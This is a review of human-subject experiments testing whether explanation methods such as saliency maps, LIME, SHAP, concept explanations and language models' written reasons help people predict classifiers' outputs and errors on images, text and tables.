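The 10-point loss comes from a study by Shen and Huang, in which 150 crowd workers guessed which wrong label a classifier had given to a photograph. The classifier labelled 78.67% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and the test photographs came from those it mislabelled. Workers in the explanation condition saw five saliency maps of each photograph together. Three came from ExtremalPerturb, which looks for the part of a photograph that alone keeps the model's output stable. These maps left 20%, 40% and 50% of the photograph visible. The fourth came from Grad-CAM, which uses the network's last image-processing layer to make a coarse heat map. The fifth came from SmoothGrad, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel and averages the result over many slightly altered copies of the photograph.

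In the first experiment, workers chose the right option 73% of the time with maps and 81% without them. However, the two conditions used different photographs, and most workers took part in both. In the second experiment, Shen and Huang used the same 200 new photographs in both conditions and assigned each worker to only one. Accuracy was 63% with maps and 73% without.

Shen and Huang also sorted the errors by their likely cause. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

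| Likely cause of the error | Experiment 1, without → with maps | Experiment 2, without → with maps | Photographs in experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model used only part of the object | 76% → 77% | 52% → 57% | 44 |
| The model named another object in the picture | 77% → 83% | 71% → 74% | 20 |
| The object looks like something else | 87% → 71%* | 84% → 66%* | 112 |
| The model went by the surroundings | 75% → 54%* | 59% → 41%* | 18 |
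| The "correct" label was itself wrong | 78% → 71% | 77% → 67% | 6 |

Nearly all of the drop in accuracy in the second experiment came from the look-alikes. On the other 88 photographs, accuracy was about 59% without maps and 58% with them.

Workers needed the least help with look-alikes, because the other four options were random and seldom resembled the photograph. The five maps, some with most of the scene blacked out, may have distracted them. Shen and Huang suggest other reasons why the maps didn't help: the methods may not be accurate enough, heat maps may be a poor format, or the maps may be least reliable on the photographs that the classifier gets wrong. Because workers saw all five maps together, the experiments can't show whether any one of them alone would have helped.

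Two studies that gave participants no explanations show how much random options can raise such scores. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 200 people strange patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled as a bagel. People picked the network's label over a random one 74% of the time. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) tested ten of the same patterns with four options each. People matched the network 49.8% of the time when the wrong options were random, but only 28.5% of the time when those options shared an obvious colour or shape with the pattern, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. People had mostly been ruling out labels that didn't fit, and the workers without maps in Shen and Huang's experiments probably did the same.

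Shen and Huang's workers also knew that the classifier had made a mistake and what the right label was. Yang and colleagues told their participants neither, and saliency maps helped them predict a classifier's errors but made them somewhat worse at predicting its correct outputs. The two results are compatible because the tasks differed. When the classifier was wrong, Yang and colleagues' participants chose between the true label and the classifier's label, so anyone who suspected a mistake could find the answer. A map that highlights the weathervane on a barn could be enough to raise that suspicion. Shen and Huang's workers had to work out which mistake the classifier had made, and the maps didn't help them do that.

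### Learning from the model's answers

People can learn to predict an image model's behavior quite quickly if they see what it does. Chandrasekaran and colleagues recruited 280 crowd workers to predict the answers and failures of their question-answering model. Each worker saw 100 photographs, all paired with the same question, such as "What time is it?" During the first 50, some workers learned after each guess what the model had answered or whether it had been right. The last 50 served as the test, and nobody received feedback on them.

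Feedback raised workers' accuracy from 62.66% to about 76% at failure prediction and from 21.27% to 51.11% at forward simulation. Always choosing the model's most common answer to the question would have scored 31.43% at forward simulation, so workers had learned more than which answers were most common. Some patterns were easy to spot. The model often answered "no" to "Is it raining?" regardless of the photograph, and it estimated the number of people from the general look of the scene.

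Some workers also received one of three explanations: a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, with the answers removed; a map of the image regions and question words that the model weighted most; or a Grad-CAM map. None made a significant difference, with or without feedback. Showing explanations only during practice did not help either. The 280 workers were spread over two tasks and many conditions, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

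The maps did contain information about failures. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained a program to predict the model's failures from properties of the question and photograph, which was right 65% of the time. A version that used Grad-CAM maps in place of the photograph's properties was right 73% of the time. But the program had learned from two-thirds of a large collection of questions and photographs, while each worker saw at most 50 examples, which may be too few to learn which kinds of map go with failure. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

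Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found a small benefit in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their 64 participants had a technical background, so they were not quite lay people. They predicted whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. To help them, they saw 12 similar photographs from the training data with the network's result for each: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half also saw saliency maps for these examples. Nobody saw a map of the photograph they were judging, so the maps couldn't give away the answer.

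Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct answer across the 14 photographs. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14, so both groups would have done better, scoring 71%, if they had always predicted that it would.

Participants tended to expect the network to be right, as did those in Yang and colleagues' study. In 67.3% of their predictions, they said the network would be right, but it was right on only 42.9% of the photographs. Across all groups, participants correctly predicted 79.4% of the network's correct detections, 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses.

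The maps had a clearer effect on what people noticed. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants which features the network responded to. Of the features named by participants with maps, 83.9% were things a map could highlight, such as the animal's legs or outline, compared with 54.6% for participants without maps. Those without maps more often mentioned the background or the colours. A heat map can mark an ear but not low contrast or blur, which are properties of the whole picture. If a network misses a horse because the photograph is dark, a map may draw attention away from the reason. Maps of missed animals were also nearly blank, because the network had detected little evidence to highlight.

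### Recognising the model's choice

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) compared heat maps with explanations based on prototypes, which are small patches of training images that a model matches to parts of a new image. They ran 19 experiments, many of which used photographs of bird species, with 50 crowd workers in each. Few lay people can tell the species apart, so the bird experiments were closer to a discovery task than most tests on photographs.

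In the main task, participants saw a photograph and four explanations, one for each of four possible species, with the names removed. They picked the explanation that they thought belonged to the correct species. In the heat-map experiments, they also picked the one that they thought belonged to the model's choice. Blind guessing would be right 25% of the time. The results for Grad-CAM on birds were:

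| | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants found the model's choice | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| Participants found the correct species | 71.2% | 26.4% |

The maps helped participants recognise what the model had chosen, even when it was wrong, but hardly helped them find the right species in those cases. One would expect this of people who don't know birds, given Chen, Feng and colleagues' second theorem.

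The other results were weaker. On ImageNet photographs, participants with Grad-CAM maps identified the model's choice 48.0% of the time when it was right and 35.6% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues also tested BagNet, a model that always chooses the class whose heat map shows the most evidence. Participants only had to find the reddest map, but on birds they did so 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, probably because the four maps looked too much alike.

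HIVE had no group without explanations, because with the names removed such a group would have had no basis for its answers. Its results can therefore be compared only with guessing and can't provide a simulation gain. When participants saw one output at a time with its explanation, they accepted 53.6% to 67.2% of the wrong outputs, depending on the method and the images. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. But participants accepted more of the correct outputs, 66.0% to 75.6%, and nobody knows how many wrong ones they would have accepted without explanations.

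### The same maps on three sets of images

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested six saliency methods in the same way on three sets of images. This is the closest thing to a test of transfer within image classification, because the methods, procedure and source of participants stayed the same.

They gathered data from 1,150 crowd workers and analysed about 720, or roughly 30 per group, after removing those who failed a practice session, a quiz or an attention check. The practice session tested whether people could use a heat map, so the results describe attentive people who could already read one. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new ones without explanations. One group saw only photographs and outputs. A control group also saw maps of eye-catching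 parts of the picture, which were unrelated to the classifier. Each of the other groups saw maps from one of the six methods.

The first set showed huskies and wolves, which the classifier had learned to tell apart by the background, such as snow, instead of by the animal. This example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), in which graduate students who had studied machine learning assessed a similar classifier before and after seeing explanations of its outputs. Almost all of them identified the role of the snow after seeing the explanations. The study had no comparison group, so a second look at the same pictures may also have helped. Colin and colleagues added a comparison group and made half of the outputs wrong, so that people couldn't succeed by naming the animal.

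The second set showed leaves from two plant families that differ in fine details such as veins and edges. The third was meant to test whether people could understand a model's failures. It showed kit foxes and red foxes, an ImageNet pair that a standard network often confused, and again half of the outputs were wrong.

Colin and colleagues report each group's accuracy relative to that of the group without explanations. The results below are expressed as simulation gains in percentage points, averaged over the three rounds. An asterisk marks methods significantly better than no explanation.

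| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | +20.9* | +7.4 | −6.3 |
| Occlusion (covers one patch at a time) | +13.3* | +7.4 | −4.5 |
| SmoothGrad | +12.4* | +9.8* | −4.4 |
| Integrated gradients | +9.5 | +8.3* | −1.3 |
| Gradient × input | +4.1 | +4.5 | −3.2 |
| Plain gradient | +4.0 | +9.6* | +0.1 |
| Control map unrelated to the model | −3.0 | +1.6 | −3.8 |
| *Accuracy without explanations* | *61.6%* | *75.2%* | *59.9%* |

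Grad-CAM was the best method for huskies and wolves and the worst for foxes. A developer who had tested it only on huskies and wolves would have had good reason to recommend it for foxes, where it did not help. The differences on foxes were not statistically significant, so they do not prove that Grad-CAM did harm. The fox result also comes from a single pair of animals, although the paper labels this set "ImageNet".

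### Why the maps helped with wolves and not with foxes

Colin and colleagues suggest that the ranking of the methods changed between these two sets partly because the cues differ in size. Snow covers a large area, which Grad-CAM's coarse patches show well. The veins and edges of a leaf are much finer, and plain gradient maps can pick them out, although these maps look like scattered noise over a snowy background.

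Colin and colleagues attribute every method's failure on foxes to the fact that a heat map shows where to look but not what to look for. A highlighted patch of snow is easy to interpret, but a highlighted ear isn't, because both kinds of fox have ears and the viewer still has to work out whether the model responds to their size, shape or colour. To test this idea, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, on a scale where 1 means identical. The scores were 0.38 to 0.41 for foxes and 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves. Neither how faithfully the maps reflected the classifier nor how complicated they looked explained the failure.

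The results for leaves fit this explanation less well. Integrated gradients had a similarity score of 0.41 on leaves, as high as any method's score on foxes, and still helped people significantly. Similarity may matter, but there can't be a single threshold above which maps stop helping.

The kind of error probably matters as well. The husky and wolf classifier made its mistakes for one reason, which a person could learn and apply to new pictures. No such rule is known for the network's mistakes on the foxes. Participants without maps predicted 58.8% of the outputs correctly after both five and 15 examples, so the extra examples didn't improve their predictions. The network's mistakes may have had no simple pattern, like the scattered errors that the assembly-line workers failed to learn in Bansal, Nushi and colleagues' experiment. In that case, no explanation of single images would have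 helped much. Colin and colleagues' design can't distinguish this possibility from one in which a pattern existed but the maps failed to convey it.

Practice also explains why maps reduced accuracy in Shen and Huang's experiments when the classifier had relied on the surroundings, but helped people predict the same kind of error in Colin and colleagues' husky and wolf test. Colin and colleagues' participants saw the background highlighted in one example after another, next to the classifier's output, and could work out the rule before the test began. Shen and Huang's workers had to interpret the maps of each photograph on the spot without knowing the output, and a highlighted background can suggest many labels.

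Practice can also make maps unnecessary. On leaves, participants who saw plain gradient maps were 13 points ahead of those without explanations after the first round but only four points ahead after the third. People were finding the cue by themselves, and the maps mainly helped them find it sooner. On huskies and wolves, participants who saw Grad-CAM maps were 22 points ahead after the first round and still 21 points ahead after the third. Few people seem to have thought of the background unless a map highlighted it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' workers may have gained nothing from explanations because they could see how the model behaved well enough from its answers.

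These results suggest that a map helps most when the model relies on one visible feature that people wouldn't otherwise suspect. Maps are therefore promising for exposing a shortcut in a faulty model. They are less promising for someone using a good model whose remaining errors are subtle and varied. With medical images, the user may also not recognise what the map highlights.

### Human tests since 2025

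Newer explanation methods are designed to supply information that heat maps leave out. Concept explanations identify visual patterns that recur across many images, such as a fox's ears, and show where each pattern appears. In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe a method that blurs parts of a picture to find out which part activates a particular feature inside the network. They tested it on 465 people using Colin and colleagues' procedure, but with photographs of otters and beavers in place of the leaf images, which were no longer available.

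On huskies and wolves, accuracy averaged 85.3% with VisionLogic and 68.2% without explanations, a significant gain of 17 points. This is no better than Grad-CAM's 21-point gain in the earlier study, although the participants and pictures differed. On otters and beavers, accuracy was 98.1% with VisionLogic and 89.0% without explanations. This gain was not statistically significant, with only 18 and 22 people in the two groups. On foxes, people with VisionLogic scored 83.8% and people without explanations scored 85.7%.

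The new fox test left less room for explanations to help than the earlier test did, although the results look similar. Participants without explanations scored about 60% in Colin and colleagues' study, but almost 86% in the new test. The scores may have been higher because the model made fewer mistakes on the new pictures, so that people could do well by naming the fox they saw. Whatever the cause, the new test does not show that concept explanations fail on hard errors, because its participants found most of the outputs easy to predict.

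Results for another concept method, CRAFT, varied even on the same pair of animals. *CRAFT* (2022) reports that the method was useful in tests of this kind. When Geng and colleagues tested it again on huskies and wolves, people who used it averaged 60.5%, nearly eight points below those without explanations, though the difference was not significant. Geng and colleagues showed the concepts as boxes on the photographs, which may have made them less clear. Small groups could also explain some of the variation. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), 32 people used CRAFT on huskies and wolves in the original test, and 35 did in Geng and colleagues' test.

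The networks that Geng and colleagues analysed all date from 2022 or earlier. It is still unknown how well people can predict the much more capable vision models of 2026, and whether explanations would help.

Several other recent studies with human participants measure something other than prediction. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 people matched a highlighted part of an image to one of five candidate concepts and described the concepts in a word or two. This tests whether people understand what a concept shows, which they need to do before they can use it, but not whether they can predict the model. *When more precision is worse* (2026) describes an experiment on whether people notice when the example images offered as an explanation are unsuitable. The classifier labels railway scenes, where it may matter whether a person is standing close to the tracks or facing them.

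*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a task closer to what users of a decision support tool do. Thirty-two people looked at photographs of products, a model's verdict on whether each was defective, and an explanation. They judged whether the verdict was right and whether the explanation had helped. The study counts an explanation as misleading if a person found it helpful but judged the verdict wrongly, which happened in 3.1% of responses for the best of three systems. This measure is useful because a test of only whether people like an explanation would record those cases as successes. But participants saw explanations from all three systems and never a verdict alone, so the study can't show whether explanations improved their judgement.

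New prediction tests with people are scarce, partly because they are expensive. Poché and colleagues note that such studies are difficult to scale and that recent work has replaced the human participants with language models.

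## Prediction tests on text and tabular models with lay participants

A heat map can mark the part of a photograph that influenced a model without showing what about that part mattered. Attributions for text and tables avoid this ambiguity because they identify a specific word or a labeled column, such as "education". If the ambiguity were the main reason saliency maps fail, attributions should improve people's predictions more on text and tables than on photographs. So far, they have clearly improved predictions in two studies of tables but have hardly helped on text.

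### Five methods on film reviews and incomes

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on text and tabular data. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Both were right a little over 80% of the time. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, so they were better prepared than most crowd workers. They gave 2,166 answers, about half in forward simulation and half in counterfactual simulation.

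The five methods gave participants different information:

- **LIME** listed five words or features with their weights.
- **Anchor** gave a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model nearly always produces the same output.
- **Decision Boundary** showed a series of small edits that would flip the output.
- **Prototype** showed the stored example that the case most resembled and the features behind the resemblance. It is a model in its own right, so it replaces the original model instead of explaining it.
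- **Composite** combined the other four.

The table gives each method's simulation gain in percentage points, with the margin of its 95% confidence interval. The first two columns combine both tasks and the last two combine both kinds of data, so every answer is counted in two columns. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain.

| Method | Text | Tables | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
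|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8* | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6* |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |
| *Accuracy without explanations* | *62.7%* | *70.7%* | *69.7%* | *63.1%* |

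LIME clearly helped on tables, although the true gain could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 points. Hase and Bansal could not distinguish any method's gain on text from zero, but they could not rule out a useful gain either. For example, Composite's effect on text could be anywhere from a 7-point loss to a 15-point gain.

The intervals are wide because only about four people, on average, tested each method on each kind of data. The table also contains 20 comparisons, so about one would be significant by chance even if no explanation had any effect. LIME's gain was about 10 points larger on tables than on text, but the margin of error for that difference is about 13 points if the two groups are treated as independent, so the study does not establish that LIME works better on tables.

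Such a difference would still make sense. Every personal record has the same columns, so a student who learns how the model treats education can use that knowledge on the next record. Words vary between reviews, so knowing the weight of "bittersweet" doesn't help with a review that doesn't contain it.

Hase and Bansal describe a counterfactual question that shows the problem. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but it labelled an edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. After participants had seen explanations, only 7 of their 13 answers were right. Anchor gave "bittersweet" as the condition for a positive label, so participants could not use it to predict the label of a sentence without that word. LIME gave tiny weights to the five words it listed, so its explanation gave no sign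 that changing three of them would flip the label.

The gains were also more consistent in counterfactual simulation, where participants could see the explanation as they answered. In forward simulation, they had to remember what they had learned from 16 explained examples, and some said this was difficult. Hase and Bansal suggest that explanations may help only when people can see them next to the case. If so, forward simulation may underestimate how much an explanation could help a clinician, who sees it while deciding.

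Participants also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. These ratings were poor predictors of usefulness. Composite was among the two best-rated methods on both text and tabular data but produced no clear gain. Prototype had the lowest rating on tabular data, yet it was the only method with a significant gain in counterfactual simulation. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in the chance of a correct prediction of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on tabular data. Hase and Bansal found no evidence of a link between ratings and accuracy, though these ranges don't rule out a modest one.

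### Editing a review while the model responds

People might need to experiment with a model before an explanation of it means much to them. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) let 173 crowd workers experiment with models that sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake. People get only about 60% of these reviews right, so participants had little knowledge of the true answers to rely on. A simple linear model got 87.8% right, and BERT, a neural network for language, got 89.8%.

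In the training phase, participants read a review and guessed the model's output. They then saw the output, the model's confidence and, in most groups, highlighted words. Next, they had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence, without changing the experience the guest described. For instance, they could turn "My husband and I" into "We", but could not add that the staff were rude. The output, confidence and highlights changed as they edited. After every two training reviews they did one test review, which worked the same way but without highlights. Over 30 reviews, they saw the model's response to about 225 versions of the text.

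For the linear model, the highlights showed the weight the model gives each word. For BERT, some groups saw highlights from LIME or integrated gradients. Others saw highlights from a "student", a linear model trained to imitate BERT. One of these groups also received a list of the 20 words that pointed most strongly to each class.

The table compares each group with participants who used the same model without explanations. All figures are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last two columns come from the test reviews, where nobody saw highlights.

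| Explanation | Simulation accuracy | Reduction in model's confidence | Reviews whose label flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model: word weights | +2.3 (−2.1 to 6.7) | +2.9 (−0.2 to 6.0) | +2.6 (−3.2 to 8.4) |
| BERT: LIME | 0.0 (−5.5 to 5.4) | −2.9 (−8.6 to 2.8) | −4.4 (−12.5 to 3.7) |
| BERT: integrated gradients | −1.2 (−9.9 to 3.1) | +1.0 (−4.6 to 6.6) | +1.2 (−6.7 to 9.1) |
| BERT: student's word weights | +3.4 (−2.0 to 8.8) | +5.0 (−0.7 to 10.7) | +7.3 (−0.8 to 15.4) |
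| BERT: student's word weights and word list | −1.7 (−6.9 to 3.6) | +14.3 (8.7 to 19.9) | +18.7 (10.8 to 26.6) |

No explanation clearly improved participants' ability to predict the models' outputs. Participants without explanations predicted 53.1% of the linear model's outputs and 57.1% of BERT's. Someone who ignored the model and judged each review with ordinary human accuracy would match either model about 58% of the time, assuming that people and models make unrelated mistakes. Participants did no better than this, even with live access to the model. The score includes every guess from the first review onwards, so it would understate any skill that people acquired late in the session.

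The result for the linear model is surprising because its explanation is complete. The model adds up a fixed weight for each word, and participants saw those weights. But to predict the output, a person must judge how dozens of small weights balance. Arora and colleagues cite an experiment on property prices in which people could simulate a linear model with two features but not one with eight.

Explanations did help people manipulate the models. Participants who had received the word list lowered BERT's confidence on test reviews by 23.6 points and flipped its label on 31.6% of them, compared with 9.2 points and 12.4% for participants without explanations. Arora and colleagues also call the smaller effect for the linear model significant, but its interval includes zero.

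Editing requires less knowledge than prediction. A person who remembers that a certain word makes a review look fake can remove it to lower the model's confidence, without knowing how the rest of the review adds up. Participants did use the highlights. The most strongly highlighted fifth of the words received about 32% to 49% of all deletions and substitutions, depending on the method. Participants also used words from the list in about a fifth of their edits, even on the test reviews. This partial knowledge of the model would help someone who wanted to fool a fake-review detector more than it would help a clinician, who has to judge the patient's case as it stands.

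The word list described how the model behaved in general, while the other explanations each described one output. Participants who saw only the highlights had to work out which words mattered across reviews, and many of these words make little sense to a reader as clues. In one review, the highlights linked "My" and "family" with fake reviews.

*Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) examines words with an unintuitive link to sentiment. Without help, only half of the participants correctly judged which sentiment such a word pointed to, and only a quarter also recognised that the model should treat it as strong evidence. Most of the additional explanations tested, which included examples of the word in use, raised the second figure. Highlighting the words a model used may therefore still leave people unable to believe the explanation or apply it elsewhere.

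### Tables on familiar and unfamiliar subjects

A second study using tabular data, the salary experiment by Papantonis and Belle, also found that explanations improved simulation. At the end of the experiment, participants answered nine multiple-choice questions about the model. Those who had seen explanations did better on the simulation questions than those who had seen only the model's predictions, but they were no better at detecting wrong predictions. Chen, Feng and colleagues' theorems allow for this combination. However, the nine questions covered five kinds of understanding, so the quiz could have missed a small improvement in error detection.

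Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, tested whether familiarity with a subject matters by running the same design in two domains. In one, 782 participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 participants predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they knew more about the first subject.

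Each participant worked through 32 cases. They made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and then made a final one. The control group received no explanation. The other groups saw one of four kinds:

- a ranking of how much each feature matters to the model overall
- the contribution of each feature to the prediction at hand
- similar cases
- a changed version of the case that would have received a different prediction

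Afterwards, the participants answered questions that tested their understanding of the model. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin assessed whether the explanations improved this understanding, helped people recognise when the model was uncertain, and led them to trust it the right amount. Many of the explanations failed on all three counts for predictions about forests. The contributions of single features met more of the criteria for predictions about reoffending than for forests. The changed cases, which are supposed to resemble the way people explain decisions to one another, didn't seem to help people trust the model the right amount even for reoffending.

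Under Chen, Feng and colleagues' first theorem, an explanation can help even people who know nothing about the subject predict a model better, but Wang and Yin's participants seem to have needed some familiarity with the subject to learn about the model at all. Perhaps people forget a list of soil or terrain measurements but remember that a model uses prior arrests because that fits a story they already have.

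The comparison is limited because the domains differed in their features, model and participants as well as in familiarity. Wang and Yin also measured how much people believed they knew, which may not match how much they actually knew about who will reoffend. Even so, the study gives reason not to assume that an explanation format that works on one tabular dataset will work on another.

### People who believe they understand

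Users may not notice when an explanation has taught them little. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for an "illusion of explanatory depth" in people who studied explanations from SHAP, a popular attribution method. Psychologists use the term for people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand the way complex things work until they have to demonstrate it. Earlier experiments had found the illusion for bicycles, tides and voting.

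SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and divides the difference between that average and the prediction at hand among the features. In this study, the model predicted the risk that a borrower would miss a payment, and the average was 32%:

predicted risk = 32% + the sum of the contributions of all features

The model used only seven features to predict the risk of a loan request. Participants saw a table of 16 requests in which red cells marked values that raised the predicted risk and blue cells marked values that lowered it. For one applicant, having three or more dependents contributed −7 points. Participants could also load new requests and invent an applicant to see what the model would predict.

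Forty people took part with a moderator present, and 107 crowd workers took part alone. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points, wrote down how they thought the model worked, and took an eight-question test. In six questions, they chose the 20-point range for a new applicant's predicted risk. In the other two, they picked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk.

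| Average self-rating, from 1 to 7 | With moderator | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Before explanations | not measured | 4.33 |
| After exploring explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

People felt they understood the model better after exploring the explanations. They then answered an average of 2.85 questions correctly in the moderated group and 2.66 among the crowd workers, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. Their answers missed the right one by a little over one step on average, compared with 1.7 steps for random guesses. So participants had learned something, but less than they thought. After seeing their results, crowd workers rated their understanding lower than they had before they saw any explanation.

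Taking the test did not reduce participants' confidence. In the moderated group, ratings of their own understanding fell when they had to write down how the model worked, and again when they learned their scores. Among the crowd workers, ratings fell significantly only after they learned their scores. Clinicians who never find out whether their idea of a model is right may not have their confidence corrected in this way. The study had no group that took the test without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations raised accuracy. It does show that self-rated understanding can rise while people remain poor at predicting the model.

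Chromik and colleagues also listened to six participants think aloud. The participants looked for rules that always held, such as a steady rise in risk with each additional dependent, and called the model "illogical" when a case broke the rule. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk and missed that gender also played a part. The model combined features, so the same value could raise the risk for one applicant and lower it for another. A SHAP table gives each cell a single number and does not show this dependence, so each explanation is easy to read but can easily lead people to the wrong general rule.

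### Language models that explain their own answers

A language model can explain its answers in sentences, which can state a rule as well as name a feature. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader can predict that it will also say penguins can fly. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether such predictions matched the models' actual answers, using yes-or-no questions that require several facts and two models that newer ones have since overtaken, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

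For each explanation, a language model wrote ten follow-up questions. Crowd workers then judged whether the original question, the answer and the explanation together implied an answer to the follow-up. They had passed an entrance exam, and their instructions were to stick to the explanation wherever it was relevant and use common sense for the rest. Chen, Zhong and colleagues calculated two scores from the follow-ups for which the explanation implied an answer:

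precision = the share of these follow-ups on which the person's prediction matched the model's answer

generality = 1 − the average similarity between these follow-ups

An explanation is general if it lets people predict the model's answers to very different questions, and precise if those predictions are right. Precision averaged about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing, and was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 82% for GPT-4. Whether the model wrote its reasons before or after its answer made little difference. Chen, Zhong and colleagues later added that human-written explanations were far more precise.

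In one failure, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because most people in Morocco are Muslim and don't commonly eat pork. A reader of that explanation would expect it to answer yes when asked whether pork belly is also hard to find there, but it answered no. The explanation's facts were correct, so checking them would not have revealed the inconsistency.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues asked people how plausible each explanation was and found almost no correlation (0.01) between these ratings and precision, although different people's ratings correlated with each other at about 0.39. Hase and Bansal had found a similar result for attributions, but with much more uncertainty.

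Nobody made predictions without explanations, so the 80% does not measure a simulation gain. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly. If they did equally well on the follow-ups, a person who knew all the right answers could have scored about 76% without any explanation by always predicting the right answer. Precision also leaves out the roughly 41% of follow-ups for which the explanation implied nothing. If people had flipped a coin on those, their overall accuracy would have been about 67%.

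Hong and Roth made the missing comparison in January 2026. Their 28 participants guessed GPT-4's answer to every follow-up question, first without its explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, roughly 15 more correct guesses in 700. Seeing the material a second time could explain part of this small rise. Confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers had changed the question:

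| Change to the question | Without → with explanation |
|---|---|
| "All" becomes "some", and similar changes of quantity | 82% → 84% |
| A key word gives way to a related one | 76% → 80% |
| The question gains supporting facts | 76% → 82% |
| A language model writes a new version (three models) | 46–58% → 47–58% |
| The question reverses an assumption | 36% → 40% |

People did well on questions that stayed close to the original, where many assumed the answer would stay the same. They did worse than a coin toss when the question reversed an assumption, for example by asking what would happen if France had a president instead of a king. Explanations didn't fix this because they dealt with the original assumption. One participant noted that GPT-4's reasoning held only "if all conditions align", and could not tell what the model would answer once a condition changed.

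Judging by their written comments, participants did best when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up. Some explanations misled them. One compared a mail carrier's job with more dangerous work, and a participant inferred that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. The comparison was persuasive but had no bearing on the model's answer. Hong and Roth also gave the test to language models, which gained far more from the explanations than people did, so the language models' results can't replace human ones.

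These results give no evidence that written reasons help people predict a model more than attributions do. The 2-point gain from written reasons is about the size of the gains Hase and Bansal measured on text, and smaller than LIME's gain on tables. No study compared the two formats on the same questions with the same people, and a sample of 28 could be too small to detect a moderate advantage for either one. Written reasons made people much more confident, which may be a drawback when accuracy barely improves.

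It is also unclear how much people were predicting the model rather than just answering the question themselves. In one check, Chen, Zhong and colleagues showed that people can follow the model's reasons instead of their own beliefs. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and made it argue for the wrong answer. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the workers must have based their predictions on the misleading argument. But the workers had been instructed to rely on the model's argument, and ordinary users are given no such instruction.

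Even a real gain in prediction could come from learning about the world rather than about the model. One participant in Hong and Roth's study read that the National School Lunch Program gives free or cheap meals to eligible students, and used this to work out the follow-up. Someone who learns a relevant fact is more likely to find the right answer, which will match the model's answer whenever the model is right. A list of weighted words can't help in this way. True facts might help a user check an answer, but they don't show where the model will fail. Separate results for follow-ups that the model got wrong would distinguish the two kinds of learning.

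The older tests are more informative in this respect. Half of the model outputs in Hase and Bansal's forward simulation test were wrong, so knowing the true labels did not help students predict them. The students still averaged 69.7% accuracy before they saw any explanation. They had either learned something about the model from its outputs or misjudged the same cases as the model.

### Text, tables and images

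Explanations have helped least with text, where neither attributions nor written reasons clearly improved people's predictions, even when people could query the model as often as they liked. Results on tabular data look better. Two studies found significant gains, though one had only a few students and the other used a short quiz. On images, gains ranged from about 21 points for huskies and wolves to none for foxes. That range is wider than the gap between text and tables, so the kind of data probably matters less than what the model has learned from it.

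Large gains seem to require a model that relies on a few recognisable features that recur across cases, such as snow behind a wolf or education in a personal record. A word that appears in one review out of a hundred doesn't meet these conditions, nor does a fox's ear if nobody can say what about it matters. This would explain why attributions did not work on text even though they named the feature. The interpretation draws on separate experiments, though, and no study has varied these conditions one at a time.

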